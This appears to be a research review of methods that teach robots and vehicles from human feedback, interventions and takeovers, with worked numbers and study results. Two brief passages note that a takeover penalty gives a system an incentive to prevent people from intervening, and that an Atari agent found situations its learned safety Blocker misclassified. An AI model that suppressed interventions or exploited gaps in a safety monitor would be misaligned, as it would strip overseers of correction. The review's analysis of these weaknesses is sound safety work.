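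The main drawback of slack is that the planner will use all of it for a trivial reduction in penalty. With a slack of 3, the robot would take the 13-step route even if the 10-step route had a penalty of only 0.1. With a weight of 1 instead, it would sensibly take the 10-step route.

In their follow-up work, Anand and Saisubramanian returned to a weighted sum of the task cost and the penalty, with both weights set to 1. In their simulated city, where a delivery robot could not avoid all damage to the grass, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 49 for one that used their method. The weighted sum sets no limit on this increase. They still learn the penalty separately and add it only when planning, so a developer can inspect or delete it without changing the task reward. If the reports had changed the task reward directly, a developer could not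 tell from the final number how much came from time and how much from complaints.

Putting the task first is the wrong order when side effects are dangerous, and Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that the order may have to change in those cases. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study the reverse order, which puts safety first. They consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. No single reward can represent that preference, so it takes two numbers, one for safety and one for ordinary reward, and the second matters only between equally safe options. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier than the alternative, and pursues the reward when both routes are equally risky.

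Shakerinava and colleagues also compare this with a third design, in which the planner maximizes one reward while keeping another within a fixed limit. They find that the best policies under an ordering keep many useful properties of ordinary single-reward policies, while policies under a limit do not. Always putting safety first would be too strict for protecting a rug, though, because a robot that was free to stay put would never deliver a box if there was any chance of smudging the rug.

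### How each form of feedback becomes a penalty

The planner needs a numerical penalty for every action in every state, but most feedback isn't numerical. Saisubramanian and colleagues assign acceptable actions a penalty of 0 and all unacceptable actions the worst penalty, which is 10 in their simulations, even though the true penalty for a mild side effect is 5.

| Feedback | What the user does | Penalty the robot records | Bias |
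|---|---|---|---|
| Random query | Gives the exact penalty for an action the robot picked at random | 0, 5 or 10 | None from sampling, but real users would misjudge the number |
| Strict approval | Rejects any action with a side effect | 0 or 10 | Mild side effects look severe |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severe side effects | 0 or 10 | Mild side effects look harmless |
| Correction | Stops the robot and names a better action | 0 for the named action, 10 for every other action in that state, 0 for any action the user let pass | Good alternatives look bad, and the data cover only the robot's usual route |
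| Demonstration | Does the whole task | 0 where the robot would have done the same, 10 where it would not | Harmless differences look like faults, and unvisited states have no data |

If a user corrects the robot by telling it to go left around the rug, the robot records a penalty of 10 for going right, even if going right was just as good. If every available action does some damage, the user names the least bad one, and the robot records that action as causing no damage.

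Demonstrations have a similar problem. The robot learns from a demonstration by comparing each action with the one its own policy would have taken in the same state, not by copying the person, and it records every mismatch as its own fault. If a person walks round the left side of a table when the robot would have gone round the right, the robot records a fault even though the person hasn't found one. The person may also take a longer route than the slack allows, in which case the robot can't follow the example even if it is a good one.

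Approval avoids these errors because the user judges each action separately. But the robot picks actions at random from anywhere in the room, so users have to judge them without seeing where they lead. Anand and Saisubramanian also tried rankings, in which the user picks the safer of two actions and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. When both are safe, the choice is random and the robot marks a safe action as unacceptable.

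The random forest then predicts penalties for states with no feedback. The 2022 study chose the forest's settings by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest. The choice of features matters more than these settings. With three kinds of surface, the two box-pushing features make six combinations, and the driving task had eight. Learning is easy with exactly the right features and so few combinations. In a real living room, the learner would have many more features to consider, most of them irrelevant to the complaint.

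### Results in simulation

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on box-pushing and a simple driving task. Each task had five layouts on a 15 by 15 grid, and the results are averages over 100 trials. In the driving task, the car could move at high speed for a cost of 1 per move or at low speed for a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle splashed water, which carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby. They allowed up to 7,000 queries.

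The researchers simulated all the feedback. The simulated user had access to the true penalties and answered immediately, so the tests included no late or accidental presses. The tests therefore compare what a system can learn from different forms of feedback under ideal conditions.

When the robot could avoid all side effects, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval needed more, but had greatly reduced side effects by 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it gave no information about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help because they gave too few examples of bad actions.

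Corrections probably did well partly because the simulated user never missed a fault. The robot treats every action the user doesn't correct as acceptable, so any fault that a real user missed would be recorded as good behaviour. Anand and Saisubramanian also found that corrections needed the least feedback, but they too simulated the user's answers. They also tested letting the user mark disapproved actions as mild or severe, which performed about the same as plain approval.

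In both 2022 tasks, the robot could also learn without a user by trying random actions in a simulator and receiving the penalties. It took a random action with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at each step, and the three settings gave similar results. The robot mostly explored near its usual route, which was often enough because that was where it would cause damage. However, the simulator can only return penalties that a designer has put into it, and the purpose of collecting user reports is to learn penalties the designer doesn't know.

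The researchers compared their planner with one based on a weighted sum, adapted from earlier work on side effects. The weighted planner did poorly at every budget when it used a penalty learned from random queries. With a perfect penalty it did much better, and sometimes nearly matched a robot that knew everything. So a weighted sum may be adequate when the penalty is accurate, and the ordering seems to help most when it isn't. The comparison is rough because the rival method relied on assumptions that didn't hold in these tasks, and the researchers had to modify it.

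When the slack was raised from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum, side effects tended to fall and the cost of the task hardly changed. In these layouts, routes with fewer side effects were therefore not much longer than the others. The minimum slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task, but in a cluttered house it could be far higher.

### When a penalty is not enough

A penalty function can only use what the robot records. To see how much this matters, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's state, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. In the driving task, they removed puddles and pedestrians from the state, leaving only the speed. Learning was worse in both tasks, whether the labels came from simulated users or from exploration.

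Suppose severe side effects occur on a tenth of the floor and mild ones on another tenth. A robot that can't tell the surfaces apart will learn the same average penalty for pushing everywhere, which is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 per step. It will predict a penalty of 15 for the 10-step route and 19.5 for the 13-step route that avoids the rug. The reports have made the clean route look worse, and extra slack won't change the robot's choice. The car is slightly better off because it can learn that high speed is sometimes bad. But it doesn't know where the puddles are, so it can only slow down everywhere, as far as the slack allows.

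Some side effects are unavoidable. If a rug covers the whole floor, every route dirties it, and the robot can at best choose the route that does the least damage. The researchers tested this in box-pushing with a slack of 15% of the expected cost. Strict approval did worse than before because it can't identify the milder side effect. Demonstrations did better than before and matched the other forms.

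The method also fails when the harm comes from a sequence of actions. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), give the example of a passenger who tolerates an occasional fast drive through a puddle but not constant splashing. In one version, fast driving through puddles with nobody nearby counts as a side effect only if it takes up more than 25% of the trip, so on a 20-step trip five splashes are acceptable but six are not. A fixed penalty per splash can't express this, because the penalty would have to be zero for five splashes to add up to zero, and six would then add up to zero as well.

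Srivastava and colleagues therefore attach labels to whole trips. Their system learns a finite state controller, a small machine that summarizes the trip so far by moving between a few internal nodes as it reads the log. At each step the controller receives true-or-false answers to a few questions, such as whether the car is in a puddle and whether it is going fast. At the end of the trip it outputs the category of side effect. Nobody observes the nodes, so the system estimates them with an alternating procedure like that of the Dawid-Skene algorithm.

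The planner then works on pairs of states and nodes. It maximizes the task reward while limiting how often each category of side effect may occur and how much expected reward the robot may lose. The limit on lost reward applies to the whole policy, so a robot at a fork can use all of its slack on one detour, which the action-by-action rule does not allow. In tests on two domains, the system outperformed the method from 2020 and 2022 on side effects from both single actions and sequences. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* describes another model that learns from categories assigned to whole runs, on the grounds that designers find numerical costs harder to specify than categories.

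A better memory doesn't make up for missing features, because a car can't count puddles if it can't detect them. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the designer supplies the questions about puddles, pedestrians and speed.

### Rearranging the room

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, propose changing the robot's surroundings instead of the robot. The user might move the rug off the robot's route or cover it with a protective sheet. Most people they surveyed said they were willing to lay such a sheet. The robot needs no new features or penalty function, and nobody has to suspend the service to test an update. A sheet also works when the rug covers the whole floor.

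The user doesn't have to guess which change to make. The robot plans its task in the current room and shares some sample routes, from which the user or a program estimates the damage. For each change on a list, the algorithm calculates

utility = reduction in penalty − cost of the change.

The algorithm picks the change with the highest utility, and the robot replans for the altered room. If the robot can no longer finish its task within its slack, the algorithm discards the change and tries another. It stops when the damage is within the user's tolerance, when no change is worth making, or when it has tried every change.

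In the box-pushing test, the cost per unit of area was 0.2 for laying a sheet and 0.4 for removing the rug. Suppose the rug covers six units and crossing it carries a penalty of 5. The sheet then has a utility of 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 and removal has 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the algorithm chooses the sheet. The robot keeps taking the same route because its model never included the rug. That missing feature made learning difficult, but it helps here because changing something the model leaves out can't disturb the robot's policy.

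The algorithm chose from 24 possible changes and found one that prevented the side effects after seeing at most five of the robot's routes. Learning from feedback did much worse with a budget of 500. When the robot didn't generalize from the feedback, it did no better than a robot that received no feedback, because it replaced each forbidden action with another that could be just as bad. Generalizing helped somewhat. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein gave this robot no slack and no information about surfaces, so feedback had little chance of working. The test shows that rearranging the room works where learning can't, but it is weaker evidence about cases where both are possible.

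This approach requires someone who knows what the robot will do, has the skill to make the change, and can put its cost on the same scale as the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a permanent change can interfere with other tasks or robots and may introduce new side effects. For example, a sheet that protects the rug from a box could jam a vacuum cleaner.

The user may also lack the right to alter the surroundings. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated up to 300 cars that jolted their passengers by driving fast over potholes. Filling a pothole helps every car that passes, whereas the feedback method required separate supervision of each car. But a passenger can't fill a pothole or lower a speed limit, so the road authority chose the changes in this simulation.

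## Learning from stops and takeovers of robots and vehicles

Suppose the owner of a floor robot sees it heading for a table leg, picks up a remote control and steers it away. Her takeover prevents a collision that a button press would only have reported. The log also records exactly when she took control, so the developer knows when the fault ended, although the mistake behind it may have come several seconds earlier. Because she steered the robot instead of just halting it, the log contains an action she thought was better.

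She could provide all this only by watching the robot with the control in her hand. Few owners do that, so most of the evidence comes from researchers and trained operators.

### Predicting the next disengagement

Engineers who test vehicles call a takeover a disengagement, and they often measure progress by how far a vehicle travels between disengagements. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used disengagements as training data for a small wheeled robot, which drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. When the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to, the person disengaged it, steered it back onto the sidewalk and re-engaged it.

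Every half metre the robot saved its camera image, its steering command and whether it was engaged or disengaged. From this log, a neural network learned to take the current image and a sequence of H future steering commands and predict the probability of being disengaged at each step. If d is 1 when the robot is disengaged and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability, training minimizes the cross-entropy

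L = −Σ [d·log p + (1 − d)·log(1 − p)],

summed over the H steps and over all the sequences in the data. This loss is largest for confident predictions that turn out wrong.

Disengagements are rare in the log, so Kahn and colleagues drew half of each training batch from sequences that ended in one. When a disengagement came before the end of a sequence, they filled the remaining steps with random commands and labelled those steps as disengaged too. The network therefore learned to predict disengagement at every later step, whatever the commands, which gives an early disengagement a larger penalty than a late one.

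To drive, the robot compares many candidate sequences and picks the one with the lowest cost

C = Σ [p + α·(a − g)²],

where a is the steering command, g is the heading towards the goal and α is a weight. Suppose that going straight gives disengagement probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 over the next four steps, and bearing left gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With α = 0 the costs are 2.1 and 0.6, so the robot bears left. It carries out only the first command, takes a new image and plans again.

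The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to 0, which left avoiding disengagement as the robot's only objective. This was sufficient because the planner controlled only the steering. A robot that also controlled its speed could get a perfect score by standing still, so it would need some reward for progress.

The training data covered 17.4 km of sidewalk over six hours and contained 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres. On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 m between disengagements with LaND, 13.4 m with a policy that copied the recorded steering, and 2.0 m with a reinforcement learning method from earlier work on cars. About a third of LaND's runs were longer than 50 m, and neither of the other methods ever reached that distance. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the reinforcement learning method from general-purpose code because its developers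 had not published theirs, so the 2.0 m may understate its performance.

They also tested whether the robot kept improving. On another 1.3 km it averaged 101.2 m between disengagements, and after training on the data from that run it averaged 218.3 m on the same stretch, which reduced disengagements from about 13 to 6. The result is encouraging for a delivery robot that repeats its rounds, but it is little evidence of how the robot would do on new streets.

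### Copying the correction

LaND does not use how the person steered the robot back. Other methods do, and they also differ in how they treat periods when nobody intervened. The table shows how three approaches apply to the robot and the table leg.

| Part of the run | Copy the correction | Also learn from quiet stretches | Treat the takeover as a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot crosses the room | Ignored | Acceptable | Reward of 0 |
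| It drifts towards the table leg | Ignored | Unacceptable | Reward of 0, then −1 on the last step |
| The owner steers it away | Copied | Copied | Added to the data, without assuming it was right |

*HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, trains a driving policy to copy a human driver's corrections. A policy trained only on recordings of good driving makes small errors that take it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by having an expert keep supplying the right action for the situations the policy gets into. But DAgger can switch control between the person and the policy from one moment to the next. Drivers may feel this as a lag in the steering and overcorrect. In the paper's variant, human-gated DAgger, the driver takes control when the car enters an unsafe situation and keeps it until they choose to hand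 it back.

After each round, the training set gains

D = {(o, a) : the person is in control},

where o is what the car observed and a is what the person did. The policy learns to reproduce a from o, using the data from all rounds so far. The car's own driving never enters the set.

Kelly and colleagues tested a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road, with a safety driver ready to intervene. The initial policy was trained on 10,000 examples of an expert's driving, and each of five further rounds added up to 2,000 more. In roughly a kilometre of test driving, the policy trained only on recordings had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions. The difference between one collision and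 none could easily be chance.

They also used the takeovers to measure risk. Their policy was a group of neural networks, and they used disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty. They recorded the uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times as high when the car started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it. A product could slow down or call for help when its uncertainty exceeds such a threshold.

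A policy can copy every correction perfectly and still need a takeover on every trip. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in which a learner reaches a fork. If it goes left, it enters a bad state, and the expert takes over and shows it how to get out. If it goes right, it avoids the problem. A learner that always goes left and then copies the way out makes no mistake by HG-DAgger's measure, because the wrong turn was its own action and never entered the training set. Similarly, a robot could learn to steer off a rug without learning to avoid it.

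### Learning from the time before a takeover

Spencer and colleagues fix this by giving labels to the learner's own actions. Their method, EIL, learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. Actions that the expert let pass are good enough and should cost no more than a threshold B. Actions shortly before a takeover are bad and should cost more than B. During the takeover, the expert's action should cost less than any alternative a′. Each violation adds to the loss:

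- good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- expert's action: Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), over all alternatives a′.

At the fork, the second line raises the cost of turning left, so the robot learns to go right.

The developer has to decide how far back from an intervention the bad stretch reaches. Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps, or about three metres for their one-tenth-scale car. This matches how far ahead the car plans, since a car that ends up in trouble has usually been planning the route there for that long.

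A human expert taught the car to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. EIL needed 311 steps of human control to learn this, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger, but it drove more smoothly. Jerkiness in steering measured 0.0135 for EIL, 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. The car swerved under HG-DAgger because its training data consisted largely of emergency manoeuvres. In simulation, however, EIL needed fewer samples than any method it was compared with.

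EIL assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour drops below a fixed standard. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), replace this with a probability that depends on what the person expects and how much trouble it is to intervene. Someone is more likely to grab the controls when a robot's arm is moving towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because more is at stake. The probability of a takeover in situation s is the average of

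Φ(ln π(a | s) − E[ln π(a′ | s)] − c).

Here a is an action the person would choose, a′ is one they expect from the robot, and π is the probability that the person would choose a given action. The difference of logarithms therefore measures how much better their own choice is than what they expect to see. E is the average over a′, and the whole expression is averaged over a. The effort of intervening is c, and the standard normal distribution function Φ turns the result into a probability.

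Suppose the person's own action is better by 2 when the robot is about to fail and no better when it is doing fine. If c is 1, they take over with probability 84% when it is about to fail and 16% when it is doing fine. Silence is then about five times as likely when the robot is doing fine, so it is useful evidence that nothing is wrong. If c is 3, because the remote control is in another room, the probabilities fall to 16% and 0.1%. Silence is then likely in both cases and provides little evidence about how the robot is doing.

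Korkmaz and Bıyık train two networks together, one for the policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. The loss is

J = λ·J₁ + (1 − λ)·J₂, with λ = 0.5.

J₁ is the cross-entropy between predicted and actual takeovers, and J₂ is the average of −ln π(a | s) over the actions the person took while in control. A robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three runs each, while methods that copied corrections hardly improved.

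MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which gave it an advantage. A study with ten participants is a better check on the formula. The formula predicted their takeovers better than a plain neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Copying corrections helps only if the corrections are good. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has done the right thing, but a car that copied this would learn to drive up to obstacles and brake hard. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) based *RLIF* on the observation that people notice mistakes more easily than they correct them well. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning.

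The penalty spreads backwards during training. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action that is certain to lead to a takeover one step later has a value of −1. The action one step before it has a value of −0.95, and the action ten steps before it has a value of about −0.60. An action that leads somewhere safe has a value of 0, so the car learns to turn away well before it would need to brake. Unlike in EIL, the developer doesn't have to choose how many steps to blame, but the learner needs enough runs to learn which early actions lead to takeovers. This reward also gives the system an incentive to prevent people from intervening.

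Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated tasks with simulated experts of varying skill. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own level | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| | 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Two-legged walking | 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| | 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| One-legged hopping | 110 | 80 | 109 | 94 |
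| | 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

RLIF far outperformed its weak experts because those experts acted badly but decided when to step in using a separate, more accurate estimate of the robot's prospects. When Luo and colleagues made that estimate less accurate, the results got worse. The last column shows the same dependence, most clearly for walking with a weak expert. Copying is much more competitive when the expert is strong. When the best walking expert took over at random with a probability of 85% at each step, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

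Their theory explains why judgement matters so much. Let V(best) be the value of the best possible policy, V(actor) that of the way the person acts, and V(judge) that of the policy the person judges by. Under their assumptions, RLIF falls short of the best policy by at most

min{V(best) − V(judge), V(best) − V(actor)} + δε / (1 − γ).

For DAgger, the first term is always V(best) − V(actor), so a person's good judgement can't make up for their poor control. The person steps in only when the robot's action is worse than their own by at least δ. The learned policy differs from the actor at one rate and from the judge at another, and ε is the larger of the two. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the last term is 20δε, so the guarantee weakens quickly as people let more faults pass.

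On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

The reward alone doesn't explain these results, because the reinforcement learning method that managed only 2.0 m in the LaND comparison used the same reward of −1 and 0. That method learned from a fixed log with a different algorithm, whereas RLIF collected new data with its latest policy in each round. Korkmaz and Bıyık found RLIF unreliable when it had only a few runs to learn from. A developer with few takeovers from skilled operators would probably do better to copy the corrections. There is more reason to use RLIF when many takeovers are available from people who notice problems but correct them clumsily.

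### A classifier that takes over the blocking

All these methods change the policy and then let it act unchecked. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a second system to check the agent's actions. While an agent learned to play an Atari video game, a person watched every frame and replaced any action that would lead to a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. Each action was recorded with a label for whether the person had blocked it, and a neural network called the Blocker learned to predict that label. After 4.5 hours, the Blocker permanently took over from the person.

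Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe, even if it also blocked some harmless actions, and raised it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The agent caused no catastrophes in either game and still played well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

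In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified. As an agent learns, it reaches states that the overseer never saw, so the Blocker would need further rounds of human labels.

A penalty without blocking did worse in all three games. The agent made far fewer catastrophic moves than one without oversight, but it never stopped making them. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. After avoiding the zone for a while, the agent forgot the penalty and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. Any system that trains on takeovers could have this problem as it improves, because its recent data will contain fewer of them. Filling half of each batch with disengagements, as LaND does, is one protection.

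The greatest obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would take years of human time for other Atari games. More human time is needed when the agent rarely attempts actions that must be blocked. Suppose a classifier needs 500 examples of blocked actions. An overseer can collect them in just over four hours if the agent attempts one every 30 seconds, but needs 500 working days if it attempts one per working day. A product good enough to sell is much closer to the second case. The overseer must also react in time, so Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down and chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could avert.

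### Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

Recent robots learn from both takeovers and practice. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A robot running the model attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert operator steps in by remote control to correct a mistake.

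A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The system uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each action, the same kind of comparison that COACH makes from button presses. If the advantage is above a threshold, the action gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy then trains on good and bad actions alike, by minimizing

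−log π(a | o) − α·log π(a | o, label),

where o is the observation and the instruction, and α is a weight. At work, the robot always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with success.

The expert's corrections get the positive label regardless of what the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. They also doubt that corrections alone are enough, because stepping in disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and corrections can't improve subtle things like speed. Amin and colleagues therefore use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and leave the details to the robot's own practice.

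The robot practised assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. The number of boxes it completed per hour doubled, and it folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the time limit. Practice without any takeovers also improved the robot's folding of T-shirts and shorts. It completed 50% more per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers, it succeeded 97% of the time. These results show that the robot can improve through practice without corrections, but it is unclear how much the corrections added to the box result because Amin and colleagues report no box-assembly run without them.

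Other developers have adopted parts of this approach. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it for a humanoid shop robot and also labels every human correction as positive. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of robots sends its experience to a shared training system, and an operator may intervene when a run seems to need correction. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) moves away from corrections, on the grounds that experts can't keep up with a growing fleet. After an initial stage with expert supervision, 96 robots learned from their own runs, and their success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. All these systems rely on experts at some stage, and none learns from a customer grabbing the robot's arm.

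### Takeovers and bookmarks in cars

Driver-assistance systems can produce far more takeovers than any laboratory, since a driver can usually take control by steering or braking. A developer can also provide a button that lets the driver bookmark a moment for later review. A bookmark is more like an ordinary fault report than a takeover, because the driver makes it after the event, leaves the car in control and doesn't demonstrate a better action.

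A company can collect such records without training on them. Kahn and colleagues describe disengagements as mainly a debugging tool, which engineers study to work out a fix, as they did for the seagulls in Boston. A company that announces it has gathered millions of takeovers may be using them only for debugging. To document that it trains on them, it would have to state what label a takeover receives, which model learns from it, and how the car drove before and after the update.

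HG-DAgger meets this standard. The car maker SAIC provided the test car, and one of its subsidiaries supported the research. But the person who took over was an expert using a separate steering wheel to avoid simulated cars. The trial shows that a real car can in principle learn from takeovers, but not what it would learn from those of ordinary customers driving to work.

### When the person is not a trained monitor

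Ordinary drivers and owners differ from these experts in skill and timing. Poor skill is easier to handle, because a developer can ignore the correction and use only the fact that someone stepped in. RLIF makes this possible, and Spencer and colleagues prove that a version of EIL can learn from emergency stops alone. Labelling every correction as positive, as Amin and colleagues do, would be risky with ordinary users, because a panicked swerve would be labelled as good driving.

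The timing of interventions is harder to deal with. Spencer and colleagues trained their human expert to step in at a consistent level of danger. They then simulated an inconsistent expert for a driving game, who often scored similar-looking situations very differently. With this expert, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but stopped improving too early. They think this is a good indication of how a novice might affect training.

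Late takeovers can even reverse a label. EIL labels the last three metres before a takeover as bad and the driving before that as good enough. If a distracted user takes over five metres after a mistake, EIL labels the mistake good enough. RLIF can still link the takeover to the mistake, provided the same mistake leads to takeovers often enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their formula uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

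Accidental takeovers do less harm if they are spread evenly, because an equal chance of an accidental penalty makes every action look slightly worse without changing how the actions rank. Luo and colleagues' simulated experts typically took over at 5% of the steps where nothing was wrong, and RLIF still learned well.

Drivers take over for comfort or convenience more often in some situations than in others. Suppose 90% of drivers take control before a motorway exit because they prefer to drive it themselves, while 40% take over when the car cuts a bend too closely. With a reward of −1 per takeover, the average penalty is 0.9 for the exit and 0.4 for the bend. The car would learn that approaching the exit is the worse fault, and more data would reinforce the error.

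The participants in the MILE study were closer to ordinary users than the researchers in other trials, but the conditions were no closer to ordinary use. They practised with the controls, watched three runs to learn what the robot could do, and then gave it their full attention. They were in control for about 30 to 40% of the time, which no owner would accept from a finished product. Before training on customers' takeovers, a developer should therefore have people sort a random sample into faults, preferences and accidents. If most are preferences, the developer can exclude takeovers in the places where these cluster, such as motorway exits, or train a separate model of what drivers like to do themselves.

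## How often to ask users, and what asking costs them

Few owners would help a robot as much as the participants in the takeover studies did, so the developer has to limit how much help the system asks for. Asking is worthwhile only if the faults it prevents would have caused the user more trouble than answering does.

### Counting the minutes

Users spend time reading and answering each query, then more time getting back to what they were doing. Even a query they ignore interrupts them. Users who are supposed to correct the robot also have to watch whole runs, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. As users tire, they answer fewer queries and get more of them wrong.

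Apart from fatigue, these costs fit into one formula:

net saving = n·p·L − q·(r + i) − w

Here n is the number of runs that benefit from what the system has learned, p is the number of faults it prevents per run, and L is the time each fault would have wasted. The user receives q queries, each taking time r to answer and time i to recover from, and spends time w watching.

Suppose learning prevents one fault per 100 runs, each fault takes five minutes to clean up, and the owner will use the robot for another 200 runs. Learning then saves her ten minutes in total.

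| What the owner does | Time saved | Time spent | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 20 queries of 15 seconds each | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Answers 60 such queries, the last 40 of which teach the robot nothing | 10 min | 15 min | −5 min |
| Answers 20 queries and needs 30 seconds after each to get back to her cooking | 10 min | 15 min | −5 min |
| Answers 20 queries and watches one ten-minute run | 10 min | 15 min | −5 min |

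With 20 queries, she saves time overall only if each query takes her less than 30 seconds on average, including the interruption. The same question can therefore save her time when she is idle but take more time than it saves when she is busy.

The extra 40 queries in the second row take ten minutes, so they would save the user time overall if they prevented more than two further faults in the 200 runs. If they teach the robot nothing, she loses those ten minutes however long she keeps it. In that case, learning still saves 50 minutes over 1,000 runs and all 60 queries take only 15, so the queries can look worthwhile as a whole even though two thirds of them were useless. A developer should therefore compare the time each new batch of queries takes with the additional time it saves.

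Early questions are also more useful than late ones. Answering 20 questions takes the owner five minutes, and each run afterward saves her three seconds on average, so she needs 100 runs to recover the time. If the robot asks the questions after the hundredth run, she never recovers it.

Suppose a user is certain to answer the first query, but fatigue makes her 3% less likely to answer each query than the one before. Twenty queries then bring about 15 answers and 60 bring about 28, so the last 40 produce fewer answers than the first 20. Wrong answers can do more damage than missing ones. If she starts approving everything to get rid of the questions, she will label real faults as acceptable, and the system will unlearn some of what it learned from her earlier answers.

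Experiments with simulated users usually leave out the burden of answering queries. In their box-and-rug experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed up to 7,000 queries. At 15 seconds each, a real owner would need about 29 hours to answer them all. The researchers acknowledge that real people respond slowly and sometimes inaccurately.

### Waiting for volunteers

A developer could avoid most of this burden by waiting for users to report faults on their own. A user who volunteers a report has already noticed the fault, so reporting it takes only a moment and adds no new interruption. But volunteered reports come in slowly. If there is one fault per 100 runs and users notice 40% of faults, a report arrives once every 250 runs on average. The owner in the example has a 45% chance of never making a report in her 200 runs, whereas the developer could send her twenty queries in the first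 week.

Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, provides an early record of how long volunteers keep giving feedback. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that it spent most of its time in a chat room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, starting a word game, quoting a newspaper or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish it with a typed command. It also counted some of the community's ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker signals.

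From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions, even though several people were usually in the room. Most users lost interest quickly or never had much. Over the five months, 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. For the great majority of users, Cobot learned almost no preference between its actions. Isbell and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of feedback, but add that many users may not have had strong preferences.

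These users were technically skilled and curious about automated agents. Owners of a household robot might respond less often because they are less interested in training it, or more often because a dirty rug matters more to them than a dull remark in a chat room.

The average reward that Cobot received fell over the five months, but data on its two most dedicated trainers suggest that the agent was not getting worse. One of them liked word games, and Cobot's policy for that user came to choose them 99% of the time. Yet both trainers gave less and less feedback. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied users see no need to keep praising correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. They also found that novelty wore off, so a popular feature could later irritate people.

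A developer could send a few queries at a constant rate to find out whether a user who has stopped reporting faults is satisfied, bored or tired. If the user still answers and approves, the silence between queries probably means little is wrong. If the user stops answering too, they have stopped helping, and the developer should no longer count silence as approval.

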